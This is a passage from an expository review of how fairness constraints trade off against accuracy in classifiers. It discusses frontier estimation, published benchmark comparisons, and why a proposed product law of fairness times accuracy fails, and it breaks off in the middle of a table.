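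Sharma and colleagues divide the soft labels into two parts. They use one part to estimate the group shares, and from those the thresholds, and the other to measure error and the parity gap. An approved person adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors, and a refused person adds c. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people above their group's threshold. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible λ until the gap is small enough. The error and gap at each value it tries trace the curve. A similar procedure works for equal opportunity.

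The estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but the constants in the guarantee are large. To guarantee an estimate of the error rate at one λ within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 34,000 soft labels in the second part alone. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are smaller. Soft labels do not solve the problem of small groups, because the approval rate is still a share of the people tested. With 50 people from group B, its standard error is about 7 points.

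The guarantee also applies only to values of λ fixed in advance. The algorithm uses the estimated gap to choose each λ, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs a further proof.

They tested the estimator on three kinds of data:

| Data | Source of the soft labels | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial records with 100 features | Calculated exactly | Artificial |
| CIFAR-10H, photographs of animals and objects | Share of about 50 human labels per image | Invented, by splitting the image categories |
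| Adult | A logistic regression's predictions | Real |

Across five runs, Sharma and colleagues' curve varied less than those of the rival methods, and it showed lower error at the same fairness gap than all of them except an algorithm called MIFPO. For demographic parity, MIFPO's curve was below theirs in almost all cases. They explain that MIFPO minimises a substitute objective that can take values lower than any classifier can achieve.

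The Adult result is the weakest because the guarantees depend on the soft labels being correct. If a model assigns a 90% chance of repaying to applicants whose true chance is 70%, their estimated error rate is 10% when the true rate is 30%. An overconfident model would produce a curve below every real classifier's, as would a correct estimate of the frontier. Comparing the predicted probabilities with actual outcomes in each group would help to show whether the curve is correct or the model is overconfident.

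### How limited training data shift errors between groups

Test-set intervals describe the models an engineer trained, but a different training sample would have produced different models. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) studies the noise from the training sample for linear regression. One model serves two groups, each group's loss is its average squared error, and unfairness is the difference between the two losses. The designer chooses a weight for each group and wants the model with the lowest weighted sum of the losses.

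To illustrate the central result with a small example, suppose the best coefficient for a single feature is 1 in the red group and 0 in the blue group, and the designer weights the two groups equally. Apart from unavoidable noise, a coefficient β gives a loss of (β − 1)² for the red group and β² for the blue group.

| Coefficient | Red loss | Blue loss | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
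| 0.5 (the best compromise) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 (an estimate from limited data) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The estimation error raises the average loss by only 0.01 but creates a gap of 0.20. Fallah and colleagues proved that, in their model, the increase in the weighted loss generally depends on the square of the estimation error, while each group's own loss usually changes in direct proportion to it. With 100 times as much data, the increase in the weighted loss becomes about 100 times smaller, but the changes in the groups' losses become only about 10 times smaller. A model can therefore be almost optimal overall and still be far from the intended point on the frontier.

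They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of training records between the groups. If the designer already knows how the features vary and correlate within each group, the group with more weight or noisier outcomes should supply more records. If the designer has to learn this from the same data, doing so adds another error that grows with the difference between the groups' best coefficients. When that difference is large, the two samples should be closer in size, even if one group has much more weight.

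Another of their bounds covers all weights at once, so it applies to the whole curve. None of these theorems concerns the parity gap of a yes-or-no classifier. In an extension to logistic regression, losses shift between groups in the same way, but this result is only an approximation for large samples.

### Before fitting a formula

Researchers testing F × A = K, or any other formula, should fix both measures before seeing the results. Otherwise they can try several definitions and keep the one that fits. Fixing F means choosing between a gap and a ratio and, for a ratio, deciding which group's rate goes on top. Fixing A means settling the labels and the mix of test records.

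Each point also needs an interval. For the lender with 950 and 50 test applicants, let F be 1 minus the parity gap, so F is 0.9, A is 0.8 and the product is 0.72. If the errors in F and A are independent, the standard error of the product is

√( (0.8 × 0.071)² + (0.9 × 0.013)² ) ≈ 0.058.

The 95% interval for K then runs from 0.61 to 0.83, which is too wide to rule out many formulas. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 34,000 test applicants in the same proportions. With groups of equal size, it would take about 7,600, which is still more than the 6,172 records in the version of COMPAS that Taufiq and colleagues used.

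Forty points on one curve are not independent measurements, because they share the same test records. A researcher can account for this by resampling the test records many times and refitting K to the whole curve each time. Repeating the training on different samples would also capture the variation that Fallah and colleagues describe.

The curve should come from several methods, because a formula that fits only one method's curve may reflect how that method works. Combining the best points from each method, chosen on separate records, gets closer to the frontier but may not reach it. If trustworthy soft labels exist, they provide an independent estimate to compare with the combined curve.

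Finally, a researcher has to keep some points out of the fit to test the law. The product law has one constant, K, which can be calculated from a single point. The law then predicts an accuracy of K/F at every other level of fairness F. The researcher can fit K on some settings and compare the law's predictions for the others with those of a straight line and of a constant accuracy. The held-out settings should cover the whole range of F. Sharma and colleagues' search concentrates its points near a gap of zero, so a useful test would require extra values of λ.

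## What have experiments across datasets found?

Some published experiments show a clear loss of accuracy when a model is made fairer, others show no loss, and a few show a small gain. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers measured and which ordinary model they used as the starting point.

### An early comparison of six datasets

Berk and colleagues wanted to compare costs across datasets whose fairness penalties had very different scales. On each dataset they trained an ordinary regression model, w\*, and then defined the "price of fairness" as

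PoF(α) = (lowest error with a penalty of at most α times that of w\*) / (error of w\*).

Error here is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If PoF(0.5) is 1.2, halving the fairness penalty raises the error by 20%.

Four of the datasets (Adult, COMPAS, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and law students' bar exam results) have yes-or-no outcomes. The other two have numerical outcomes: the violent crime rates of US communities and the lengths of prison sentences. Tightening the fairness requirement raised the error only mildly on COMPAS and the sentencing data, but steadily on the law school and community crime data.

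Part of this variation may reflect how predictable the outcomes are. A constant prediction has no fairness penalty, so the price of fairness can't exceed the error of the best constant divided by the error of w\*. If w\* explains a share R² of the variance in the outcome, this limit is 1/(1 − R²). The limit is 1.11 if w\* explains 10% of the variance and 2.5 if it explains 60%, so a low price of fairness may only mean that the model had little accuracy to lose.

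The increase in squared error from making a model fairer is also a poor measure of how much less accurate decisions become. If the predicted probability of repayment for someone who repays drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 still approves the loan.

### Selecting a fixed number of people

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases in which a public programme had places for only a few of the people who needed it. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

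| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in San Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 students | Students too old for their grade, and others |
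| Help for DonorsChoose projects | Not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured performance by precision among the people selected, which is the share of places that went to true positives. They measured fairness by the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, the share of people in need in each group whom the programme reaches. Without adjustment, every setting had a large disparity. In Johnson County, the selected models reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people in need.

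The adjustment gives each group its own threshold. It first ranks the members of each group by predicted risk, using an earlier cohort whose outcomes are known. It then selects people from the top of each list, keeping the share of true positives found about equal across groups, until all the places are filled. This determines how many places each group gets. Rodolfa and colleagues then applied these numbers to a later cohort, as an agency would have to do in practice.

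In a first test on one Johnson County cohort, they adjusted every model they had trained. Precision changed by an average of −0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. They then repeated the comparison over 5 to 10 cohorts in each of the four settings. Disparities shrank substantially. No difference in precision exceeded 1 point, and none was statistically significant (p = 0.47 to 0.84). A significance test on so few cohorts can miss a real loss, so the small size of the differences is better evidence than their lack of significance.

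Aupperlee (2021), in *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, an announcement from the researchers' university, reported that the team had removed disparities "without a loss of accuracy". Precision and overall accuracy are different measures, but when the number of places is fixed, one determines the other. If b is the base rate, s the share of people selected and P the precision, then

accuracy = 1 − b − s + 2sP.

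San Salvador had about 300,000 students a year, so the share selected, s, is 1/30. At that share, a 1-point drop in precision lowers overall accuracy by 0.07 points. Choosing students at random would roughly halve precision, from about 50% to 25%, but lower accuracy by less than 2 points. Precision is therefore the stricter test, and the result carries over to overall accuracy as long as the programme selects the same number of people.

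Rodolfa and colleagues suggested why a limit on places matters to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose a programme has 500 places and starts by selecting everyone, in either group, whose predicted probability of the outcome is above 60%. To equalise the true positive rates, it moves 20 places from one group to the other. If the people who lose their places have an average probability of 62% and those who gain them 58%, the programme reaches 0.8 fewer true positives on average, and precision falls by 0.16 percentage points. If the cut-off is further down the list, each extra place adds fewer true positives, so the programme may have to move many more places to close the same gap. This explanation does not carry over to a lender that can approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above one half, because the lender has no fixed number of places.

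They therefore expected larger losses of accuracy where resources are less limited, or where the data predict the outcome much better for one group than for another. But when they varied the number of places available in Johnson County, precision was the same with and without the adjustment at every number they tried.

They also tested a method that builds a fairness requirement into training. When they selected the 500 people with the highest scores from that model, the disparity was no smaller than with an ordinary model. The method had equalised the groups at its own threshold, but the cutoff for the top 500 fell at a different score.

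### How good was the ordinary model?

Fairness and accuracy can both improve when the starting model is badly tuned. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) used tuning to look for fairer models that were no less accurate. On each of four datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods and kept the fairest one that was at least as accurate as the ordinary network on a separate set of records.

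The table gives their test results for adversarial training, with one of the parity gaps they measured on each dataset:

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy, ordinary → fairer | Parity gap, ordinary → fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 68.8% → 69.4% | 14.5 → 2.6 points |
| Adult | Gender | 85.4% → 85.6% | 18.4 → 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing | Age | 89.7% → 89.7% | 1.0 → 0.8 points |
| Heritage Health | Age | 86.0% → 86.4% | 39.7 → 38.9 points |

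COMPAS was the only dataset on which most of the gap disappeared. On the health data, the improvement that didn't reduce accuracy removed just 2% of the gap between age groups. Different settings reduced that gap to 30.8 points but lowered accuracy to 85.5%.

Islam and colleagues suggested that the fairness penalty improved the COMPAS results by reducing overfitting, since the ordinary networks did much better on their training data than on new data. They also pointed out that several models can make the same number of errors but spread them differently between groups, so a developer can pick the fairest without losing accuracy. Both explanations are plausible, but the fairness methods also had ten times as many attempts. When Islam and colleagues tuned only the weight on fairness and kept the ordinary network's other settings, no model for Adult or the bank data was both fairer than the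 ordinary network and at least as accurate on the records used for selection.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reached a more pessimistic result. They applied 17 methods to seven types of model on eight tasks drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, the bank data and a medical survey. One method worked on only six of the tasks, which left 938 combinations, and they ran each combination 50 times.

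Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations, while fairness improved significantly in only 46%, averaged over four fairness measures. So these methods often reduced accuracy without significantly improving fairness. In a quarter of cases, fairness and performance both got worse.

These percentages show how often losses occurred but not how big they were. Chen and colleagues called an effect large if it was at least 0.8 standard deviations of the results from repeated runs. On the Adult dataset, where each test set had about 13,600 records, chance alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a loss of 0.25 points could count as large.

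They also compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the more common label. Reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts, beat this baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs. The worst method, a version of calibrated equalized odds, did so in only 13%.

Chen and colleagues used a software library's default settings for their three traditional types of model. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that differences between the underlying models had confounded many earlier comparisons. A new fairness method may look good only because it comes with a better model.

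Their remedy, "unprocessing", takes a model trained to be fair and sets a separate threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model could have been without a fairness requirement. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one on a validation set, and adjusted its thresholds again to meet equalized odds at various levels of strictness.

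In one study, researchers trained 11,000 models in 11 experiments on six datasets. The main experiments used five tasks from US census surveys and compared 20 combinations of models and fairness methods, with 50 versions of each. In these experiments, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

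Accuracy still fell as the fairness requirement became stricter, so the result concerns only which method loses the least accuracy. It fits the theory, because separate thresholds are optimal when a model's probabilities are exact. *Retiring Adult*, a 2021 paper co-written by Hardt, had conjectured that no method would beat adjusted thresholds on its census tasks.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Some of these methods also gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training, possibly because they used more computing time. One took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. A researcher who compared only the finished models could have credited fairness with a gain that came from extra computing.

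Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found, for images and for models that combine images with text, that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialised fairness methods. No method was best on all datasets. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Methods that add a fairness penalty had pronounced trade-offs.

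### The measure can reverse the result

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of fairness measure changed how often the methods seemed to work:

| Fairness measure | Combinations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Parity gap | 59% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 52% |
| Average of the true and false positive rate gaps | 50% |
| Difference in error rates | 24% |

A method that tries to remove information about the group from the data ranked first of the 17 methods for the parity gap but 15th for the difference in error rates. Reducing one gap can widen the other. In the version of the Adult dataset that Chen and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has no parity gap, but its error rate is 31% for men and 11% for women, a difference of 20 points.

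The performance measure matters just as much. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on five census tasks and on the school data with two sets of labels. In predicting who has public health insurance, they measured some results by accuracy and others by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An ordinary neural network had an AUROC of 81.2%. Adjusting its thresholds for each group reduced this to 70% or less, because that method is designed to produce yes-or-no decisions, not scores. When they measured accuracy instead, the same method was among the best.

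They also varied how finely they divided people into groups. For each group they calculated how far its approval rate was from the average, as a share of the average, and took the largest deviation. With sex, age and race considered one at a time, the ordinary network was 78.8% accurate, and two of the methods gave these results:

| Largest deviation allowed | Separate thresholds | Exponentiated gradient |
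|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% |

Exponentiated gradient, a version of the reductions method, was 49.6% accurate, but demographic parity doesn't require accuracy that low. Predicting the same label for everyone on this task satisfies demographic parity exactly and, by *Retiring Adult*'s figures, is 70.2% accurate. Exponentiated gradient was one of the best of the methods that change the data or the training in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, which combined it with decision trees and measured equalized odds. A method's results on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another, even when the data come from the same survey.

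Fairness requirements that covered combinations of attributes, such as Black women over a certain age, were harder to meet than requirements for each attribute separately. Cruz and Hardt saw something similar when they compared more racial groups. On the income task, the most accurate model's largest equalized odds gap was 16 points when they compared white and Black people and 38 points when they compared four groups, so a study with two groups has less unfairness to remove.

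Overall accuracy also doesn't show which groups gain and which lose. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on tabular data. All of them tended to narrow gaps by lowering the privileged group's rate of positive predictions and raising the unprivileged group's. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's rate rose significantly in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell significantly, with a large effect, in 31% to 63%. Earlier work on images and text had more often found worse predictions for both groups. Overall accuracy could fall by the same amount in either case.

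### Base rates and the room for a loss

*Retiring Adult* introduced the census tasks that most large comparisons now use. The tasks cover all 50 US states and Puerto Rico, so researchers can repeat an experiment with the same survey questions and a different population. The paper reports an experiment on the income task with a separate model trained in each state. Adjusting the models to meet demographic parity between racial groups lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by almost 5% in others.

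They also rebuilt the original Adult data with exact incomes so they could move the $50,000 threshold. Parity reduced accuracy considerably more when the task was to predict incomes above about $25,000. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so at that threshold the two labels are almost equally common, and a classifier that always predicts the same label is right only about half the time. At $50,000 it is right about 76% of the time, which leaves less accuracy to lose.

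Changing the threshold also changes the base rates. In 1994, about 24% of all people, 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. As the threshold rises, every group's base rate approaches zero, so the differences between them must shrink. The experiment therefore changes both the gap in base rates and the balance of the labels, and it doesn't show which of them causes the loss of accuracy. None of the large comparisons varied the base-rate gap while holding everything else fixed.

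The room for a loss is easier to work out, since parity need never cost more than the difference between a model's accuracy and a constant classifier's. *Retiring Adult* gives both figures for the whole country:

| Task | Constant classifier | Boosted decision trees | Most that parity need cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Has public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 points |
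| Same address as a year ago | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 points |
| Employed | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 points |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 points |

On the address task, any sensible fairness method will appear to lose almost no accuracy, because the model barely beats a constant prediction. A loss of 2 percentage points would erase the model's entire advantage over that prediction, but less than a tenth of its advantage on the employment task. Comparing datasets only in percentage points hides this difference.

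The measured losses can also exceed what parity requires. In another experiment on the income task, adjusting a nationwide model reduced the parity gap between white and Black people from 17.7 to 0.3 points, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. Suppose that a tenth of the people in the data are Black. Approving another 17.4% of them would narrow the gap by the same amount and change 1.74% of all decisions, so it would lower accuracy by at most 1.74 points even if every new approval were a mistake. If that share is right, at least 0.8 points of the 2.5-point loss came from the method.

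Applying the adjustment in each state separately gave 80.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction. Most of the accuracy advantage came from using a separate model for each state, which was more accurate even without an adjustment.

A model that satisfied parity in one state often violated it in another, where its accuracy could be higher or lower. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data and tested on each year up to 2018 became slightly less accurate, but their parity gap hardly changed.

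In a larger 2025 study, *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues ran 5,940 experiments with ordinary engineering steps, such as rescaling features, filling in missing values and balancing the data. They too found that the effect on fairness depended on the dataset and the configuration.

### Whether the classifier may use group membership

Separate thresholds work only if the decision-maker knows each person's group at the time of the decision, and Rodolfa and colleagues' adjustment has the same requirement. Defrance and colleagues point out that this is often infeasible and raises privacy concerns. Cruz and Hardt's result is therefore most useful to organisations that are allowed to collect and use data on group membership.

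Other methods need to know a person's group only during training. Berk and colleagues compared a single model for everyone with separate models for each group. The difference was small on most datasets, but on the law school data the single model had a much higher price of group fairness. On the Adult data, the single model had a lower price of individual fairness, which they measured by comparing pairs of similar people.

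That second result is possible, even though separate models can do everything a single model can, because the increase in error is measured relative to each setting's own starting point. Separate models may start with a lower error and a smaller penalty, so reducing the penalty further can raise their error by a larger proportion even if they do better on both measures.

The problem is more pressing for classifiers built from large language models, because a company that rents a closed model can't retrain it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts the model's outputs instead. Its method turns each record into text, leaving out sex and race, and prompts the language model for the probability of each label and of each group. It then uses these probabilities to make fairer decisions, much as Menon and Williamson proposed with two ordinary models. The experiments covered five datasets,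 including Adult and the census income task, and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

Language models have not replaced the older methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluated methods for reducing bias on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. Cruz and Hardt had avoided COMPAS because of errors in how the data were collected, and German Credit because it is small, dates from the 1970s and does not record sex reliably. These problems also affect the results of newer models tested on the same datasets.

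### Does one curve fit several datasets?

None of these studies found a single curve that fits several datasets. Berk and colleagues came closest to testing for one, although they did not fit a formula. Their definition starts every dataset at a relative penalty of 1 and a relative error of 1. On that scale, some of the six curves stayed almost flat while others climbed steadily, so they did not share a common shape. The limit of 1/(1 − R²) suggests also rescaling each curve by its largest possible loss of accuracy, but they did not report that test.

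An average over many tasks can form a smooth curve even if the tasks have quite different trade-offs. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluated models that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one. It used 120 census tasks and 12 tasks from other sources, one of the widest ranges so far. By default, it reports accuracy and fairness averaged over the 120 census tasks. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the average doesn't show whether the tasks share a common curve.

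The product law can also be tested directly on the published figures, with F defined as 1 minus the parity gap. K is calculated from the ordinary model's results, and the law then predicts the fairer model's accuracy. In the table, "fair representations" is a method that transforms the data before training to hide group membership.

| Data and method | Parity gap, before → after | Accuracy before | Accuracy the law predicts | Measured accuracy |
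|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, separate thresholds | 17.7 → 0.3 points | 81.7% | 67.4% | 79.2% |
| The same, state by state | 16.9 → 0.6 points | 82.8% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| Census income, fair representations | 17.7 → 16.6 points | 81.7% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS, adversarial training | 14.5 → 2.6 points | 68.8% | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| Adult, adversarial training | 18.4 → 14.9 points | 85.4% | 81.9% | 85.6% |

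The census rows come from *Retiring Adult* and the others from Islam and colleagues. With separate thresholds, the law predicts a loss five to six times the measured loss. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the margin of error on these census accuracies is about a tenth of a point. The law underestimates the loss for fair representations, a method that lost 3 points of accuracy and gained almost no fairness.

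## What shape can the best possible curve have?

If F × A = K held for the frontier, the frontier would be a hyperbola, which lies below the straight line between any two of its points. When F is 1 minus the parity gap, a frontier cannot have this shape, because a decision-maker can reach the straight line by choosing at random between the two classifiers at its ends.

### Tossing a coin between two classifiers

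Suppose a lender has one classifier with F = 0.6 and A = 0.9 and another with F = 0.9 and A = 0.6. The product of F and A is 0.54 for both, as the law requires. The lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which classifier to use.

Half the decisions come from each classifier, so the expected accuracy is 0.75. Each group's approval rate is also the average of its rates under the two classifiers. The parity gaps were 0.4 and 0.1, so the new gap is 0.25 if both classifiers favour the same group, or 0.15 if they favour different groups, because the gaps then partly cancel. F is therefore at least 0.75, and the product of accuracy and F is at least 0.5625.

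The same thing happens with any two classifiers that have the same product K but different fairness. If the lender uses the first with probability w, the new product is at least

(wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂) · (wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂) = K + w(1 − w)(F₁ − F₂)(A₂ − A₁).

One classifier is fairer and the other more accurate, so the last term is positive. The mixture is therefore better than the law predicts, so the law cannot describe the best possible curve. A frontier can meet a given hyperbola at most at two levels of fairness, and if it meets it at two, it lies above the hyperbola between them.

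Menon and Williamson proved a general version of this result. Their function cost(τ), the smallest increase in error at fairness level τ, is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. To prove this, they mix the best classifiers at two levels of fairness. The mixture has the average of their errors and at least the average of their fairness, so the best classifier at that average level has no more error than the mixture. Sharma and colleagues use the same convexity to narrow the range of λ that their algorithm searches.

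Convexity means that each further equal step towards parity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before. Under the product law, each step lowers accuracy by less than the one before. With K = 0.54, raising F from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers accuracy by 12.9 points, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 7.5.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the shape for a sample of people whose true labels are known. With randomised rules, the achievable pairs of utility and disparity fill a polygon. The best trade-offs lie on a straight line from the perfectly accurate classifier to the best one with no disparity, as in the earlier example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4. This matters in discrimination cases because a firm whose classifier is less useful than the best one with no disparity could have removed the disparity without losing any utility.

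### Where the mixing argument stops

The argument needs randomised classifiers. Without them, the achievable pairs in such a sample form a dense grid of points instead of a filled polygon. Applicants may also object to a lottery, but a lender could get nearly the same result by using an irrelevant detail instead, such as whether the application number is odd or even.

The fairness measure must also average properly when classifiers are mixed. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, describe a classifier by eight numbers: the true and false positives and negatives in each of two groups. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are linear equations in these numbers, so mixing two classifiers that satisfy one of them gives another that does too. Predictive parity, which requires approved people to turn out positive equally often in each group, is a quadratic equation. Mixing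 can break it:

| | Group A: approved, of whom positive | Group B: approved, of whom positive |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10, of whom 9 (90%) | 40, of whom 36 (90%) |
| Second classifier | 40, of whom 24 (60%) | 10, of whom 6 (60%) |
| Coin toss between them | 25, of whom 16.5 (66%) | 25, of whom 21 (84%) |

Menon and Williamson warn that their convexity result does not cover the disparate impact ratio, and a small example shows why. Suppose a lender can tell exactly who will repay. Group A makes up 20% of the applicants and has a base rate of 50%, while group B has a base rate of 25%. The perfect classifier has a ratio of 0.5. The cheapest way to raise the ratio to r is to refuse some of group A's repayers, which gives

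best accuracy = 0.9 + 0.05/r.

This frontier curves below the straight line between its two ends. At a ratio of 0.75, the best accuracy is 96.7%, while the line is at 97.5%. Tossing a coin to choose between the perfect classifier and the most accurate one at parity gives 97.5% accuracy, but a ratio of only 0.67. The curve is a hyperbola plus a constant, and the ratio times the accuracy (r × A) still rises along it from 0.5 to 0.95.

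The Fairness Score that Arthur and colleagues report includes this ratio, so the mixing argument does not apply to it. The argument also does not apply to one method's trade-off curve, which can have any shape. But if such a curve bends inward and the fairness measure is linear, mixing two of its models can improve on it. Cen and colleagues build this mixing into their procedure by training several models and taking the lower convex hull of the results, the tightest outward-bending boundary around them, as the frontier.

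### What the constant classifier implies for K

A classifier that always predicts the more common label has an F of 1 and an accuracy equal to that label's share. The best accuracy at full parity is therefore at least that share. If the law holds along the whole frontier, K equals this best accuracy, so K is at least the share of the more common label, which is never below one half.

This test needs no randomisation. It also works for the Fairness Score, which is 1 for a classifier that approves everyone. Arthur and colleagues' results list how many test records had each label, so anyone can compare the constant classifier with ordinary naive Bayes:

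| Dataset | Test records, negative and positive | Accuracy of approving everyone | K from ordinary naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,798 and 2,574 | 58.9% | 0.520 |
| COMPAS | 164 and 180 | 52.3% | 0.495 |
| Framingham | 342 and 576 | 62.7% | 0.580 |

K is too low on all three datasets. On Adult, for example, the law predicts that a perfectly fair classifier is 52.0% accurate, but approving everyone is 58.9% accurate. Ordinary naive Bayes is not necessarily on the frontier, so this result alone does not refute a law restricted to the frontier, but it does show that K cannot be calculated from just any classifier.

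The lower limit on K also rules out the product law for the disparate impact ratio, provided the lender knows each applicant's group and can randomise. Starting from a ratio of r, the lender can reach parity by changing decisions only in the smaller group. This affects at most a share (1 − r)/2 of all applicants, so accuracy falls by at most (1 − r)/2. Under the product law, accuracy would fall from K/r to K, a drop of K(1 − r)/r. Because K is at least one half, this drop is larger than (1 − r)/2 whenever r is below 1.

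### How much accuracy does 1% more fairness cost?

Under the product law, multiplying F by 1.01 divides A by 1.01, so 1% more fairness always costs about 1% of accuracy. On COMPAS, Arthur and colleagues' full method raised the Fairness Score from 0.556 to 0.812 and lowered accuracy from 88.95% to 82.26%. For changes this large, logarithms give the average rate:

ln(0.8226/0.8895) / ln(0.812/0.556) = −0.078/0.379 ≈ −0.2.

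Each 1% gain in fairness therefore reduced accuracy by about 0.2%, a fifth of what the law predicts. The result is almost the same when F is defined as 1 minus the parity gap.

The rate at which accuracy falls as fairness rises is not constant within COMPAS either. Compared with the full method, separate thresholds without blending gave a Fairness Score 3% higher and an accuracy 6.4% lower, a loss of about 2.3% in accuracy for each 1% gain in fairness. On Adult and Framingham, accuracy rose along with fairness, so there was no trade-off to measure.

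When F is 1 minus the parity gap, the mixing argument also rules out F^k × A = K as a formula for the frontier, where the exponent k adjusts how fast accuracy falls as fairness rises. For every positive k, the curve A = K/F^k lies below the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out F^0.2 × A = K, even though it would match the change from the original classifier to the full method on COMPAS.

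### How the data set the shape

A convex curve can still have many shapes. Menon and Williamson's earlier example, with one feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1, illustrates this. In the simplest case, everyone above 0 belongs to group A and everyone below 0 to group B.

They compare two ways in which the label can depend on x. In the first, the probability of a positive label jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. In the second, it rises smoothly as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), from 27% at the bottom to 73% at the top. The most accurate rule is the same in both cases: approve everyone above 0, which means all of group A and nobody in group B. Working out the frontier for the parity gap gives:

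| Parity gap | Best accuracy, sudden jump | Best accuracy, smooth rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 100% | 62.0% |
| 75 points | 87.5% | 61.6% |
| 50 points | 75% | 60.5% |
| 25 points | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.8% |

With the jump, every reversed decision is certainly a mistake, so the frontier is a straight line. With the smooth rise, the rule first reverses decisions for people with probabilities near one half, which barely lowers accuracy. Later reversals affect people with more extreme probabilities. Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and closing the second half lowers it by another 4.6.

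With the sudden jump and the boundary between the groups at 0.5, the frontier is flat at first, with accuracy at 100% until the permitted gap falls below 67 points. This is the range described earlier, in which fairness can increase without reducing accuracy. Below 67 points, accuracy drops in a straight line, by a quarter of a point for each point removed from the gap, and reaches 83.3% at parity.

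Menon and Williamson also proved that when people come in a finite number of types, finding the best classifier is a linear program, meaning that its goal and limits are all linear. The solution to a linear program changes in straight segments as a limit tightens, so the frontier for such a population is also made of straight segments, with a corner wherever the best rule begins to change its decisions for another type of person.

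### Can accuracy suddenly drop?

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, asked whether the curve can have breaks. They measured unfairness by equalized odds, as the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, and considered four shapes:

| Shape | Their conclusion |
|---|---|
| Continuous | The usual shape when the features fully reveal the group |
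| Sudden fall in accuracy as fairness rises | Possible when the features reveal the group only partly |
| Sudden fall in fairness as accuracy rises | Impossible |
| Sudden fall in both | Impossible |

They rule out the last two shapes by changing a few decisions at a time. Starting from any classifier that is less than maximally accurate, a designer can switch a small set of decisions to match those of the most accurate classifier. Accuracy then rises slightly and fairness changes only slightly, so the curve has no break there. This assumes that the designer can single out arbitrarily small sets of people. If there are only a few types of people and no randomisation, the designer can change decisions only in jumps.

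A sudden fall in accuracy is possible because fairness can have a local peak. In one of their examples, each person has a score with a standard deviation of 2. In group 1, qualified people average 10 and unqualified people 3. In group 0, the averages are 6 and −1. Half the population is qualified and in group 1, a quarter is unqualified and in group 1, and the rest is divided equally between qualified and unqualified people in group 0. The classifier approves everyone above a single cut-off. For these distributions, the results are:

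| Cut-off | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
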